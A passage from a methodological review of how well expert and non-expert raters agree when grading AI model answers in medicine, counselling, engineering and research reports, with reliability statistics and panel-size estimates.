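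Disagreement varied somewhat between medical fields. It was 20.8% in family medicine, 25.0% in ophthalmology and highest in vascular surgery (31.8%, but on only 44 items). No two fields differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. Criteria that called for a value judgment, such as whether a reply was "appropriate", caused slightly more disagreement than factual ones. The length of the reply made no clear difference.

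None of this was enough to predict which items would divide the physicians. A model using simple features of the text ranked a disputed item above an undisputed one 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model using a numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing (48.5%). Researchers who want to send only the disputed replies to a third physician will therefore have to collect two grades on every reply first.

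### How many physicians the figures imply

Borgohain and Mariathas don't recommend a panel size, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If both physicians mark "met" 77% of the time, they would disagree by chance on about 35% of items (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). They actually disagreed on 22.5%, so kappa is about 0.36 (1 − 0.225/0.354). If we treat this kappa as the reliability of one physician, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the following estimates.

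| Physicians per item | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.90 |

By this estimate, HealthBench's usual two physicians give a reliability of only 0.53, and reaching 0.8 takes seven physicians. A study needs that many if it must have a dependable label on every item, but comparing only the average scores of two models takes fewer grades per item.

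Seven physicians may be too few for ranking replies on a single criterion. Part of the 0.36 comes from some criteria being easier to meet than others, which doesn't help distinguish between replies on the same criterion. Without that part, one physician's reliability is about 0.26, and a panel would need twelve physicians. If half of the criterion's share reflects physicians' own readings of the criteria, it would need nine. All these estimates assume that the physicians make independent errors.

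Measured agreement also depends on the mix of replies. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had two physicians grade one reply to each, using criteria written for that conversation. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgments, slightly less often than the physicians in the original dataset. But they marked only about 48% of the criteria "met", so less of their agreement could be due to chance, and kappa was 0.51. With that kappa, the same formula implies that four physicians are needed for a reliability of 0.8.

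### Is the disagreement built in?

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the limit on agreement is "largely structural", and that better rubrics or automated sorting of items won't raise it on their own. They base this on how little of the variance they could explain. Missing context and borderline quality each accounted for about 3%, and nothing else they tested reduced the unexplained variance much.

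But disagreement that nobody can predict may still be avoidable. Suppose two physicians have the same 20% chance of disagreeing on every item, perhaps because the instructions don't say how strictly to read the criteria. No feature of the items could then predict which ones they will disagree on, so all of the variance would be unexplained. Clearer instructions might still halve the rate of disagreement.

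Missing context explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, but this figure makes the possible benefit of adding the missing details look much smaller than it is. The physicians disagreed on 19.2% of the labelled items. If they had disagreed on the items with missing context at the same rate as on the others, the overall rate would have been 13.3%, almost a third lower. The actual effect of adding the details could be smaller, because those conversations may also differ in other ways. Borgohain and Mariathas do recommend closing such gaps in context.

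The dataset also can't show how much of the disagreement comes from momentary lapses, since no physician graded the same item twice. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge this and make repeat grading their first priority for future work. Averaging over more physicians would reduce the effect of both lapses and lasting differences of opinion, so neither sets a fixed limit on a panel's reliability.

Some flaws in the rubrics are clearly fixable. Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench conversation in which one criterion awarded 7 points for suggesting that the user skip or split doses of an antidepressant, while another deducted 10 for making that suggestion without advising the user to consult a psychiatrist. Another criterion ended mid-sentence. These criteria applied to individual conversations and aren't among the 34 in the physician dataset, so they don't account for the 22.5%.

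Rewording doesn't always help, though. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a language model clarify the five HealthBench criteria on which a panel of automated graders disagreed most. The automated graders' macro F1 against the physicians' majority verdict fell by 0.023, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. This is little evidence about whether clearer criteria would help physicians agree, because the physicians had graded with the original wording. Han and Kim also excluded ties, which removed nearly all the items on which physicians had disagreed.

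Both papers treat disagreement between physicians as a limit on how well automated graders can match them, but that limit is higher than the physicians' agreement with each other. If one physician's reliability is 0.36, two physicians' grades correlate at 0.36, while an automated grader that estimated every item's true value perfectly would correlate with one physician's grades at 0.60 (the square root of 0.36). The limit rises with the size of the panel, and the same grader would correlate with the average of seven physicians' grades at about 0.89. Disputed items also don't explain all of the automated graders' mismatches. In Ren's test, GPT-5 differed from the physicians on 28% of the items where the physicians agreed.

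## Studies in which several experts grade the same answers

Most HealthBench items have only two grades from a large pool of physicians, so researchers can learn little about why any two physicians disagreed. When a small panel grades every answer, researchers can see which members are strict and which questions the panel disagrees on, and they can ask members why. Agreement in four such panels ranged from almost none to almost perfect.

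### Three psychiatrists and 360 mental health replies

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. Four language models replied to each message. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rubric and grading practice examples, then independently graded all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors. They didn't know which model had written which reply.

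| Factor | Single-rater ICC | Alpha | Mean grade, A | Mean grade, B | Mean grade, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
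| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Agreement was poor on every factor, and even the average ICC for all three psychiatrists was only 0.223 to 0.556. But psychiatrists also disagree about real patients. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

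The alpha of −0.203 for boundaries means that the psychiatrists' grades for the same reply were further apart than grades drawn at random from the whole set. A steady difference in severity is enough to produce a negative alpha. For example, three raters who gave every reply a 4, a 3 and a 2 respectively would have an alpha of about −0.5. The psychiatrists' grades were close to this pattern. Psychiatrist C gave 92% of replies a 2 for boundaries, while A's grades ranged from 3 to 5, and their averages were 1.69 points apart. Jafari and colleagues instead take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist graded a reply high, the others graded it low. A rough calculation from the published grades suggests that an ICC that ignores differences in severity would be between 0.2 and 0.3 for this factor, which is better than 0.087 but still poor.

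The psychiatrists disagreed more about dangerous topics. A grade was typically 0.60 points from the panel's average on replies about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 on self-harm and 0.46 on ADHD. Disagreement was slightly greater on replies that might reinforce hallucinations than on those about suicidal thoughts. The 0.14-point difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was statistically significant but small on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.02 to 0.26).

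### What the psychiatrists said about their grades

After the grading, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found three different clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A first considered whether a reply could hurt someone, and mostly passed replies that avoided harm. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and so failed safe replies cold enough to make someone close the chat. C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually can't know. C therefore gave a high grade for boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

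Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came from coherent clinical philosophies and that better measurement would not resolve it. The interviews support this well for boundaries, where C's stated rule explains the long run of 2s, but less well for the other factors.

The rubric for the harm scales gives a 5 to replies with no foreseeable harm, so if C followed it, C's high grades mean that C saw the least danger of the three raters. The paper instead interprets them as a sign that C saw the most danger, and presents this as part of a consistent, demanding outlook. If C read the scale backwards, some of the disagreement was a mistake.

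The interviews also came after the grading, and people can usually find a principle that fits what they have already done. B mentioned another source of disagreement that has little to do with philosophy. Raters had to imagine who would receive each reply, and they might imagine different people. Researchers could reduce this disagreement by describing the user. Missing context was also the clearest predictor of disagreement in HealthBench.

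Even the disagreement over boundaries came partly from the rubric. A reply earned a 2 if it had no disclaimer and offered a diagnosis or treatment plan, and a 4 if it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care where needed. Neither description fits a reply that recommends seeing a doctor, makes no diagnosis and has no disclaimer. Rater A seems to have given weight to the referral, and rater C to the missing disclaimer. Asking separately whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it refers the user to a professional would probably remove much of the disagreement. The psychiatrists would still differ on whether a disclaimer is necessary, but separate grades would make that difference visible.

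Vague criteria also led to poor agreement among eight emergency clinicians. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, Gerhardinger, Straub and colleagues (2026) reported ICCs of 0.054 for length and detail, 0.021 for completeness, −0.175 for empathy and −0.180 for clarity. They suggest that the clinicians understood terms such as "empathy" differently, and they warn that estimates from so few raters and such a coarse scale are unstable. The design probably lowered the ICCs further, because the clinicians gave one grade per criterion to three models' answers taken together for each of 15 patient questions, which hid any differences between the models. When the clinicians compared the answers directly, they chose ChatGPT's as the best 60% of the time, against a third by chance, so they shared some view of quality.

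### Fifteen counselling experts

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, used a larger panel but held no session to align its members' grading. Fifteen experts, 11 of them with at least ten years of counselling experience, graded 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. One language model played the counsellor and another played a client with a problem at work. Eight to ten of the experts graded each session.

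The scales came mostly from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. The single-rater ICC was 0.20 for both empathy and encouraging clients to talk about change, 0.25 for overall quality and 0.26 for partnership with the client.

The average ICCs for these four scales were much higher, at 0.79 to 0.84, but the Spearman–Brown formula gives those values only for a panel of 15, and no session had more than ten raters. With nine, the typical number, reliability would be about 0.69 to 0.76, which is a better guide to how far the reference labels can be trusted. Kiuchi and colleagues call the average ICCs descriptive and warn that they don't directly estimate the reliability of the sessions' mean grades.

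The single-rater ICC was only 0.03 on the fifth scale, which measured how well the counsellor handled a client's arguments against changing. The simulated clients hardly made any such arguments. The experts described them as compliant and rated their naturalness at 4.65 out of 10. Because the sessions gave little chance to use this skill, the low ICC is weak evidence about the experts' reliability as graders.

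The panel could still detect a large difference between counsellors. GPT-4-turbo scored 1.11 points higher for partnership and 0.93 higher for empathy with instructions that set out a step-by-step counselling procedure than with instructions only to be supportive. Each expert who graded a client's session with one version also graded that client's sessions with the others, so differences in how harshly the experts graded cancelled out. The average of 54 grades per version on each scale was steady enough for the comparison, even though one expert's grades were unreliable.

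### Thirty clinicians and one patient

*CDTD-Agent* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a still larger panel of 30 senior clinicians, all at least associate chief physicians and 28 with more than ten years of experience. They graded six care plans written by two doctors and four AI systems for the same diabetes patient. The plans combined Western medicine, traditional Chinese medicine and lifestyle advice.

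The single-rater ICC was 0.045 for diagnosis and 0.771 for Western treatment, with the other six criteria in between. For the mean rating of all 30 clinicians, the ICC was 0.585 for diagnosis and 0.990 for Western treatment.

It would be natural to conclude that the clinicians could judge treatment but not diagnosis. The published means and standard deviations suggest another explanation.

| | Diagnosis | Western treatment |
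|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest mean grade for a plan | 3.70 and 4.33 | 1.37 and 4.07 |
| Typical standard deviation of grades for one plan | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Single-rater ICC | 0.045 | 0.771 |

The clinicians' grades for a given plan were only slightly closer together on treatment than on diagnosis. The ICCs differed mainly because all six plans had similar diagnoses, while three had treatment sections that the panel considered very poor. If the treatment sections had varied in quality as little as the diagnoses did, the ICC for treatment would have been about 0.07. This is an extreme case of the restricted-range effect described earlier.

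Both estimates also come from only six plans. The 95% intervals were 0.009 to 0.259 for diagnosis and 0.556 to 0.953 for treatment. Adding clinicians makes each plan's mean grade steadier, but measuring how well clinicians agree on diabetes care in general would take more patients and more plans.

The treatment grades could also be wrong, despite a reliability of 0.990. The plan from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, had the lowest mean grade for treatment (1.37). Two clinicians later checked the three general-purpose models' plans against eight areas of care, such as thyroid problems and medication safety. They found that Doubao's plan dealt adequately with five areas, and GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's with none. The panel may have been reacting to a serious fault that the checklist gave little weight to. Zhang and colleagues can't tell, because they didn't ask the 30 clinicians for their reasons.

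### Engineers checking calculations

Engineers agreed far more when they checked worked solutions to exam-style problems. In *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), 15 engineers graded 300 solutions by five language models. Three engineers covered each of five branches of engineering, such as civil or chemical. They marked whether each step was correct, whether the solution reached each required intermediate value, and whether the final answer was right.

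Fleiss' kappa was 0.781 for the steps, 0.880 for the intermediate values and 0.966 for the final answers. Gull and colleagues deliberately included many final answers with several parts or with formulas instead of single numbers, so these were not especially easy to mark.

Some evidence also suggests that the engineers were accurate. In a separate task, three engineers per branch reviewed the programs that generate the benchmark's problems. The researchers had mixed four faulty programs into each branch's set without identifying them, and every engineer rejected all four. The engineers also solved sample problems by hand before seeing the official solutions, and 459 of 504 comparable results were within 1% of the official ones. None of the other three panels had a similar check.

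The engineers also judged a broader question, whether the reasoning in each solution was sound. Their verdicts almost always matched whether the final answer was right, so they seem to have used the answer as a shortcut. An overall verdict of this kind adds little to a check of the final answer, even when the raters agree closely.

### Agreement of an expert with himself or herself

Gull and colleagues also had each engineer relabel seven solutions without seeing their earlier labels. The two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.828. The engineers sometimes changed their own labels, which helps to explain why they disagreed with each other.

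The paper doesn't break the 0.828 down by type of label, but it may refer mainly to labels for steps. In that case, it would be only a little higher than the corresponding figure between different engineers, 0.781, and most of the disagreement about steps would come from lapses and close calls that the same engineer might decide differently on another day. Dividing 0.781 by 0.828 would then give a rough estimate, about 0.94, of how well the engineers would agree if each were perfectly consistent.

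The psychiatrists graded each reply only once, which Jafari and colleagues note among the study's limitations. Their averages clearly show lasting differences in severity, but nobody knows how much of the other disagreement would remain if they graded the replies again. A second round would have been especially useful here because panels with the same single-rater ICC can disagree for different reasons. Suppose the ICC is 0.3 on two panels. If raters' repeat grades have a reliability of 0.9 on the first panel and 0.4 on the second, most of the disagreement on the first reflects lasting differences between raters, while most of it on the second is inconsistency within each rater.

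A grader that scores consistently may still judge poorly. In the counselling study, one automated grader, Claude Opus 4.8, gave fairly consistent scores for overall quality when it graded the same sessions three times (a single-run ICC of 0.82), but its scores were on average 1.17 points higher than the experts'.

### Seniority and checkable questions

The table shows the lowest and highest agreement in each panel. The engineers' figures are kappas and the others are single-rater ICCs, so small differences between panels mean little.

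| Panel | Least agreement | Most agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 psychiatrists | Boundaries: 0.087 | Active listening: 0.295 |
| 15 counselling experts | Arguments against change: 0.03 | Partnership: 0.26 |
| 30 senior diabetes clinicians | Diagnosis: 0.045 | Western treatment: 0.771 |
| 15 engineers, 3 per branch | Solution steps: 0.781 | Final answers: 0.966 |

Most of the counselling experts and nearly all the diabetes clinicians had at least ten years of experience, but two of them chosen at random would often have graded the same answer differently. Agreement was highest where raters could check a calculation and lowest where they had to decide what a good reply should be like, for which psychiatrist B said there is no objective test.

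The best evidence for this comes from the engineering panel, where the same engineers agreed more about whether a final answer was right than about whether a step was wrong or merely unusual. Comparisons between panels are weaker evidence because the panels also differ in profession, scale and range of answers. The psychiatrists' grades fit the idea less well, because the ICC was lower for correctness (0.204) than for active listening (0.295), although correctness ought to be easier to check. The wide range in the diabetes study mostly reflects how much the plans differed, so it doesn't support the idea either.

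### Whether a larger panel would help

Averaging grades from more psychiatrists can make a panel's mean more reliable, so Jafari and colleagues' argument that neither averaging nor a larger pool of raters can resolve disagreements like the psychiatrists' is too strong as a claim about reliability. If other psychiatrists differ from one another about as much as these three did, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that a panel's mean would reach a reliability of 0.8 with ten psychiatrists for active listening, 16 for correctness and 42 for boundaries. For boundaries, 10 to 16 might be enough if the aim is only to rank replies and everyone grades all of them, because differences in the graders' severity then don't affect the ranking. These estimates are rough because they are based on only three psychiatrists.

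The stronger part of their argument is that the mean can misdescribe the reply. Suppose A gives a reply with no disclaimer a 4 and C gives it a 2. The average is 3, the rubric's score for replies with a partial disclaimer, which neither psychiatrist thinks this reply has. Hiring 40 more psychiatrists would make the average more precise, but it wouldn't describe the reply any better.

A precise average can still help to estimate the average grade psychiatrists would give and to show that they prefer one model to another. But a developer who trains a model to maximise the average could end up with replies that include half a disclaimer and satisfy neither group.

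A larger panel would also be the best way to test the theory of three outlooks. With only one psychiatrist for each outlook, researchers can't distinguish the effect of the outlook from that of the individual. If 30 psychiatrists described their outlook before grading, researchers could check whether those who put safety first agreed more with one another than with the rest. If they didn't, the three outlooks would look more like the personal habits of the original psychiatrists.

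### What to do when experts disagree on principle

The simplest option is to publish the spread of grades along with the mean. "Two-thirds of psychiatrists would accept this reply, and one-third would reject it for having no disclaimer" is more useful to a hospital than an average of 3.2. But estimating such shares takes more than three raters. If a third of psychiatrists would reject the reply, the standard error of the estimated share is 27 percentage points with three raters and 9 with 30.

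Jafari and colleagues suggest going further and keeping separate labels for each approach. Experts would state their approach before grading, and a developer could give more weight to the one that suits the product. A crisis line might prefer raters who put immediate safety first. Choosing is harder for the developer of a general chatbot, who can't know whether the next user will be in crisis or just curious about ways to cope with stress.

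Separate labels for each outlook also require more raters. If the single-rater ICC among psychiatrists with the same outlook were 0.5, each outlook would need four of them to reach a reliability of 0.8, or 12 for three outlooks. A panel of three would have only one psychiatrist per outlook, so all three sets of labels would be unreliable.

The remaining option is adjudication, in which experts review disputed items and agree on a verdict. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would have helped. Their psychiatrists had already discussed the rubric for 90 minutes, and they worry that more discussion would produce conformity instead of independent judgment. They also argue that adjudication assumes a correct answer exists, and that one psychiatrist would have had to give up a defensible position.

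These objections apply to questions of value but not to questions of fact. The engineers gave written reasons for the steps they had marked as wrong, then reviewed the 255 steps they had disagreed on, again without seeing who had given which label. This is sensible for calculations, where a second look can uncover a mistake. It would also suit parts of the psychiatrists' task, such as judging whether a reply contained a disclaimer or gave outdated advice about a drug.

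Whether every reply should include a disclaimer is a policy decision. The organisation responsible for the chatbot can decide openly, after hearing from psychiatrists and patients, and write the policy into the rubric. Raters who disagree with the policy can still apply it consistently, and the organisation can publish how many disagreed.

Jafari and colleagues also propose using disagreement as a warning, so that a chatbot behaves more cautiously or calls in a person on topics where experts disagree. This seems reasonable for whole topics such as suicide, where many grades show the same pattern. It would work less well for single replies with three grades each, because many of the disagreements would be due to chance. Having the same experts grade the disputed replies again would show which disagreements persist.

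## Comparisons of senior, junior and non-expert raters

The counselling experts often disagreed with one another despite their long experience, as did the diabetes clinicians, but neither panel had a junior group for comparison. In other studies, people at different career stages, or experts and members of the public, have graded the same answers. These studies can help show whether senior raters grade more severely, agree more with one another and give more valid grades.

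Raters' severity, the validity of their grades and their agreement with one another are separate matters. Suppose a model recommends a drug that interacts badly with another medicine the patient takes, and only senior physicians know about the interaction. The seniors will correctly fail the answer while the juniors pass it, so the seniors will look severe. If the seniors instead fail an answer only because they dislike its tone, they are just as severe, but their grades are no more valid than the juniors' grades. In both cases the juniors could agree perfectly with one another.

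### Severity

Five medical studies compare raters by seniority. (A resident is a qualified doctor who is training in a specialty.)

| Answers graded | More experienced raters | Less experienced raters | Who graded lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye questions | 1 ophthalmologist | 1 resident | The ophthalmologist |
| Blood count reports | 2 physicians with over 10 years' experience | 2 physicians with 5 years' experience | The seniors, slightly, on one model's treatment advice |
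| Radiology questions | 3 residents in years 3 to 5 | 4 residents in year 2 | The seniors, for one of two models |
| Hand surgery cases | 34 surgeons | 18 residents | No detectable difference |
| Hip cases | 5 consultants | 10 residents and fellows | The residents and fellows |

In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026), a senior ophthalmologist and a resident graded the same 640 answers to eye questions taken from YouTube comments. They agreed 83.8% of the time on whether an answer was accurate (kappa 0.664), and the ophthalmologist gave lower average grades for accuracy, completeness and empathy. With only one rater at each level, the difference in grades could reflect individual habits rather than seniority. The ophthalmologist had also written the reference answers, and the criteria counted any answer that contradicted them as inaccurate,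 so the ophthalmologist may have noticed contradictions that the resident missed.

In the blood count study, *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, Ye, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared how often two senior and two junior raters gave a grade below 3 out of 5. For Grok 4's advice about managing the patient, 3.8% of the seniors' grades (46 of 1,200) and 2.5% of the juniors' (30 of 1,200) were that low. For its preliminary diagnoses, each pair gave 13 low grades. Both raters in a pair graded each answer on six criteria, which made 12 grades per answer, so the seniors' 16 extra low grades could have come from as few as two answers.

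The radiology study, *Supporting Radiology Resident Education and Clinical Decision-Making With Large Language Models* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), found no significant difference between junior and senior raters when it combined the grades for two models (4.15 from juniors and 4.08 from seniors). But juniors graded ChatGPT-o1 higher than seniors did (3.81 against 3.63, p = 0.02). The published averages imply that both groups gave the other model, DeepSeek-R1, about 4.5, so the gap between the models was larger in the seniors' grades (about 0.9 points against 0.7). The seniors seem to have been more willing to mark down the weaker answers, rather than stricter in general.

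Seven raters are too few to show that seniority caused this difference, though. Even if all four juniors had been more generous than all three seniors, a rank test on the seven raters' averages would give a p-value of 0.057. The reported p-value of 0.02 must depend on the number of answers graded, and grading more answers reveals little about how other residents would grade. The "seniors" were also all still in training, and Eminovic and colleagues warn that fully qualified radiologists might have caught errors that the whole panel missed.

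The hand surgery study had far more raters. Dietrich, De Pellegrin and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does ChatGPT-4o Reason?*, surveyed members of the Swiss professional society about three cases with more than one reasonable treatment. They found no significant differences between surgeons and residents. However, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true gap was at least about 0.8 to 1.2 points on the five-point scale, so it would probably have missed a gap like the one in the radiology study. Given the spread of grades in this survey, detecting a gap of 0.3 points on a single answer would take roughly 210 people in each group. Dietrich and colleagues rightly say that their result does not show that the groups are equivalent. The groups were also less distinct than their names suggest, since the surgeons' experience ranged from 0 to 34 years.

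In the hip study, the seniors were clearly more generous. Long, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Retrieval-augmented clinical decision support for structured hip-joint disease assessment*, asked 15 doctors to diagnose 74 cases and then grade a system's assessment of each one. Consultants gave an average of 4.39 for diagnostic precision, and residents and fellows gave 3.51. The gaps for recognising features on scans and for management were also about 0.9 points. (The paper describes the consultants as applying "more stringent" criteria, but its own table shows the opposite.)

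One possible reason is that the junior doctors marked down correct assessments that contradicted their own mistaken diagnoses. The juniors diagnosed correctly 73.5% of the time, the consultants 94.6% and the system 85.1%. If these errors were independent, the juniors would share a correct diagnosis with the system about 18 percentage points less often than the consultants would. Even if each of these extra mismatches lowered the system's score by two points, they would explain less than 0.4 points of the 0.9-point gap. The rest may come from differences in confidence, local habits or ideas of what a score of 4 means.

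Together, these studies do not support the claim that senior raters are generally stricter. Researchers who need to adjust for severity should measure it directly by having all raters grade a common set of answers.

### Agreement within each group

Only the blood count study reports agreement separately for seniors and juniors. Its ICCs are for the mean of two raters, and the lowest was 0.602, for juniors rating the clarity of GPT-5's answers. For Grok 4, only two ICCs were above 0.75, both for seniors (0.782 for accuracy and 0.825 for safety). The formula for panel size gives a single-rater reliability of about 0.43 for the ICC of 0.602 and about 0.70 for the ICC of 0.825.

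This is weak evidence that experience helps, because each figure describes a single pair of raters. Among the essay markers described earlier, reliability ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 across pairs from the same panel, with no difference in seniority to explain it. Ye and colleagues had also trained all four raters on practice reports until kappa reached 0.7. Such training is good practice for a study of models, but it may have reduced the difference between seniors and juniors.

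Elsewhere, individuals look to differ more than most groups do. The single-rater ICCs in the hand surgery study were 0.11 to 0.25, with surgeons and residents combined. Long and colleagues report ICCs of 0.79 to 0.84, but these must describe the average of all 15 doctors. Single raters could not reach such high absolute agreement, because the gap between consultants and juniors alone accounts for more than a third of the variance in the grades. Converted to one rater, the ICCs are about 0.20 to 0.26.

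Adding another rater, junior or senior, may therefore improve reliability more than replacing a junior rater with a senior one. The replacement may improve validity more, depending on what the senior rater knows about the particular question.

### Knowledge of the exact question

Years of practice are a rough guide to how much a rater knows about a particular topic. A surgeon with 20 years' experience may know less about a new implant than a junior colleague who has just finished a research project on it. HealthBench's data showed no detectable benefit from matching physicians to questions by specialty, but that test was weak.

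Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested closeness to the topic more directly. They studied ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which AI systems answer computer science questions with long reports that cite published research. An automated grader scores each report on four measures:

- relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question
- coverage, the share of necessary points that the report includes
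- citation precision, the share of citations that support the claims they accompany
- citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support

The researchers hired five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, and compared their judgements with the automated grader's in two settings.

In the "near-expert" setting, four computer scientists sorted existing questions into those within, near or outside their expertise. Each then graded reports on five questions, preferably from the "within" group and never from the "outside" group, so these raters were far from novices. In the "deep-expert" setting, the same four and a fifth expert each wrote five new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and graded the reports that answered them. Using mostly the same people strengthens the design, because a difference between the settings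 is less likely to come from differences in the raters' temperament or training.

For each question, an expert read three reports, marked irrelevant paragraphs, rated the coverage and checked several citations. The researchers used these judgements to compare the reports in pairs. The expert and the automated grader agreed if, for example, both sets of marks made report A more relevant than report B. Ties were possible, so guessing among the three outcomes would give about 33% agreement.

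| Measure | Agreement, near-experts | Agreement, deep experts | Correlation, near-experts | Correlation, deep experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Coverage | 58.3% | 60.0% | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Citation precision | 50.0% | 50.7% | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Citation recall | 63.3% | 53.3% | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Average of the four | 66.7% | 58.7% | 0.42 | 0.33 |

All these figures compare one expert with the automated grader. They do not show how well experts agreed with one another, because each question in these settings had only one expert. (When pairs of experts ranked reports on randomly assigned questions in another part of the study, they agreed on 55.0% of comparisons.)

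On relevance, agreement with the automated grader was 43.3% for near-experts and 54.7% for deep experts. But the grader's scores correlated more strongly with those of near-experts on every measure. Both relevance results can be true because the two statistics treat ties differently. If an expert and the grader both find two reports equally relevant, that counts as a match in the percentage but adds nothing to the correlation. Deep experts may have matched the grader on more ties without agreeing with it more on how to order the other pairs.

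Hwang and colleagues conclude that the automated grader can judge a report much as a general researcher would, but not as someone who works on the exact topic would. They suggest that deep experts expect more of the evidence behind a claim, which would explain the lower agreement on citation recall. This is plausible, but the samples are small. The relevance figures come from 60 and 75 comparisons, and the 11-point gap has a standard error of about 9 points even if every comparison is independent. The settings also used different questions, and those that experts write about their own research may be harder to grade. The researchers also had to replace Elicit, one of the AI systems. Its reports had caused much of the earlier disagreement between people and the grader, so one might have expected its removal to raise agreement.

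#### When experts reviewed their disagreements

The researchers then took ten questions from each setting and showed the experts 151 passages on whose relevance the experts and the automated grader had disagreed. The experts also saw the grader's reason, where there was one. They could keep their own judgement, switch to the grader's, or call the difference subjective.

Experts in both settings kept their own judgement 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts switched to the grader's judgement more often, while deep experts more often called the disagreement subjective. The difference between the settings was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the test counted 151 passages, and at most five people made the judgements.

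A near-expert might switch because the grader's explanation reveals a real mistake. For example, a paragraph about an unfamiliar algorithm may look off-topic until someone points out that it solves the problem in the question. But a near-expert may also be easier to persuade with a fluent explanation that is wrong. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because nobody established which judgement was correct. Researchers could test this by including some explanations they know are false and counting how often each group accepts them.

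The deep experts' responses also suggest that more knowledge may not lead to a single right grade. Someone who knows a field well can see why a colleague might include a paragraph that they themselves would leave out. The experts also valued different qualities when they ranked whole reports. One expert's rankings followed their own marks for relevance and coverage most closely, while another put much more weight on citation recall.

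Hwang and colleagues recommend deep experts for judging detailed content and near-experts for checking automated graders meant to stand in for general users. Using near-experts this way works for qualities such as relevance, where the grade partly measures the user's view. It is riskier for facts, because a general user and a near-expert may both miss the same error. Asking experts to sort the questions by how well they know them, as in this study, takes little effort and gives researchers more information than a job title does.

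### Experts and crowd raters

The gap in training is much wider between experts and crowd raters, whom researchers recruit online for short tasks. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared the grades of three communication experts with those of crowd raters and the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experts graded 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They answered 21 questions, such as whether the supporter asked about the other person's feelings, from four rating schemes.

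| Comparison | Median weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.58 |
| Experts' median grade with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 |
| Experts' median grade with the crowd's average | 0.33 |

The crowd gave higher average grades than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd raters gave supporters credit for good intentions, while the experts graded what the supporters wrote. In one conversation, the supporter replied that everyone wishes things were different. The experts considered this dismissive because it treated a personal difficulty as something that happens to everybody. Of four crowd raters, one agreed with the experts, one thought the reply validated the person's emotions, one thought it encouraged the person to say more, and one thought it showed understanding.

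The comparison somewhat favors the automated grader, because its instructions included three examples that the experts had graded, and the researchers compared its grades with the experts' median rather than with one expert's grades. The experts' agreement may also be partly due to their shared background, since all three co-wrote the paper and one had trained with another.

Crowd raters did better on some specific questions. After up to an hour of training, their kappa with the experts' median was 0.70 on whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, while pairs of experts reached only 0.35 to 0.56. They still agreed less than the experts did on whether the reply explored the person's experience, with a kappa of 0.51, compared with 0.74 to 0.84 between experts.

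#### When the crowd may be closer to the truth

In one of the rating schemes, raters judged how far a reply would make its recipient feel understood, accepted or cared for. The recipients had also rated this themselves, so the panel's grades could be checked against theirs. On six of the nine questions, the crowd agreed with the recipients more closely than the experts did (median kappa 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts).

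The crowd's grades were therefore more valid than the experts' if the grade is meant to predict how the recipient feels, even though the two sets of grades agreed poorly. Kumar and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the recipients and the crowd may both have given high grades out of politeness, which would raise the kappa between them. A rank correlation would help to settle this, because it does not depend on the general level of the grades and would show whether the crowd could tell which replies had helped most.

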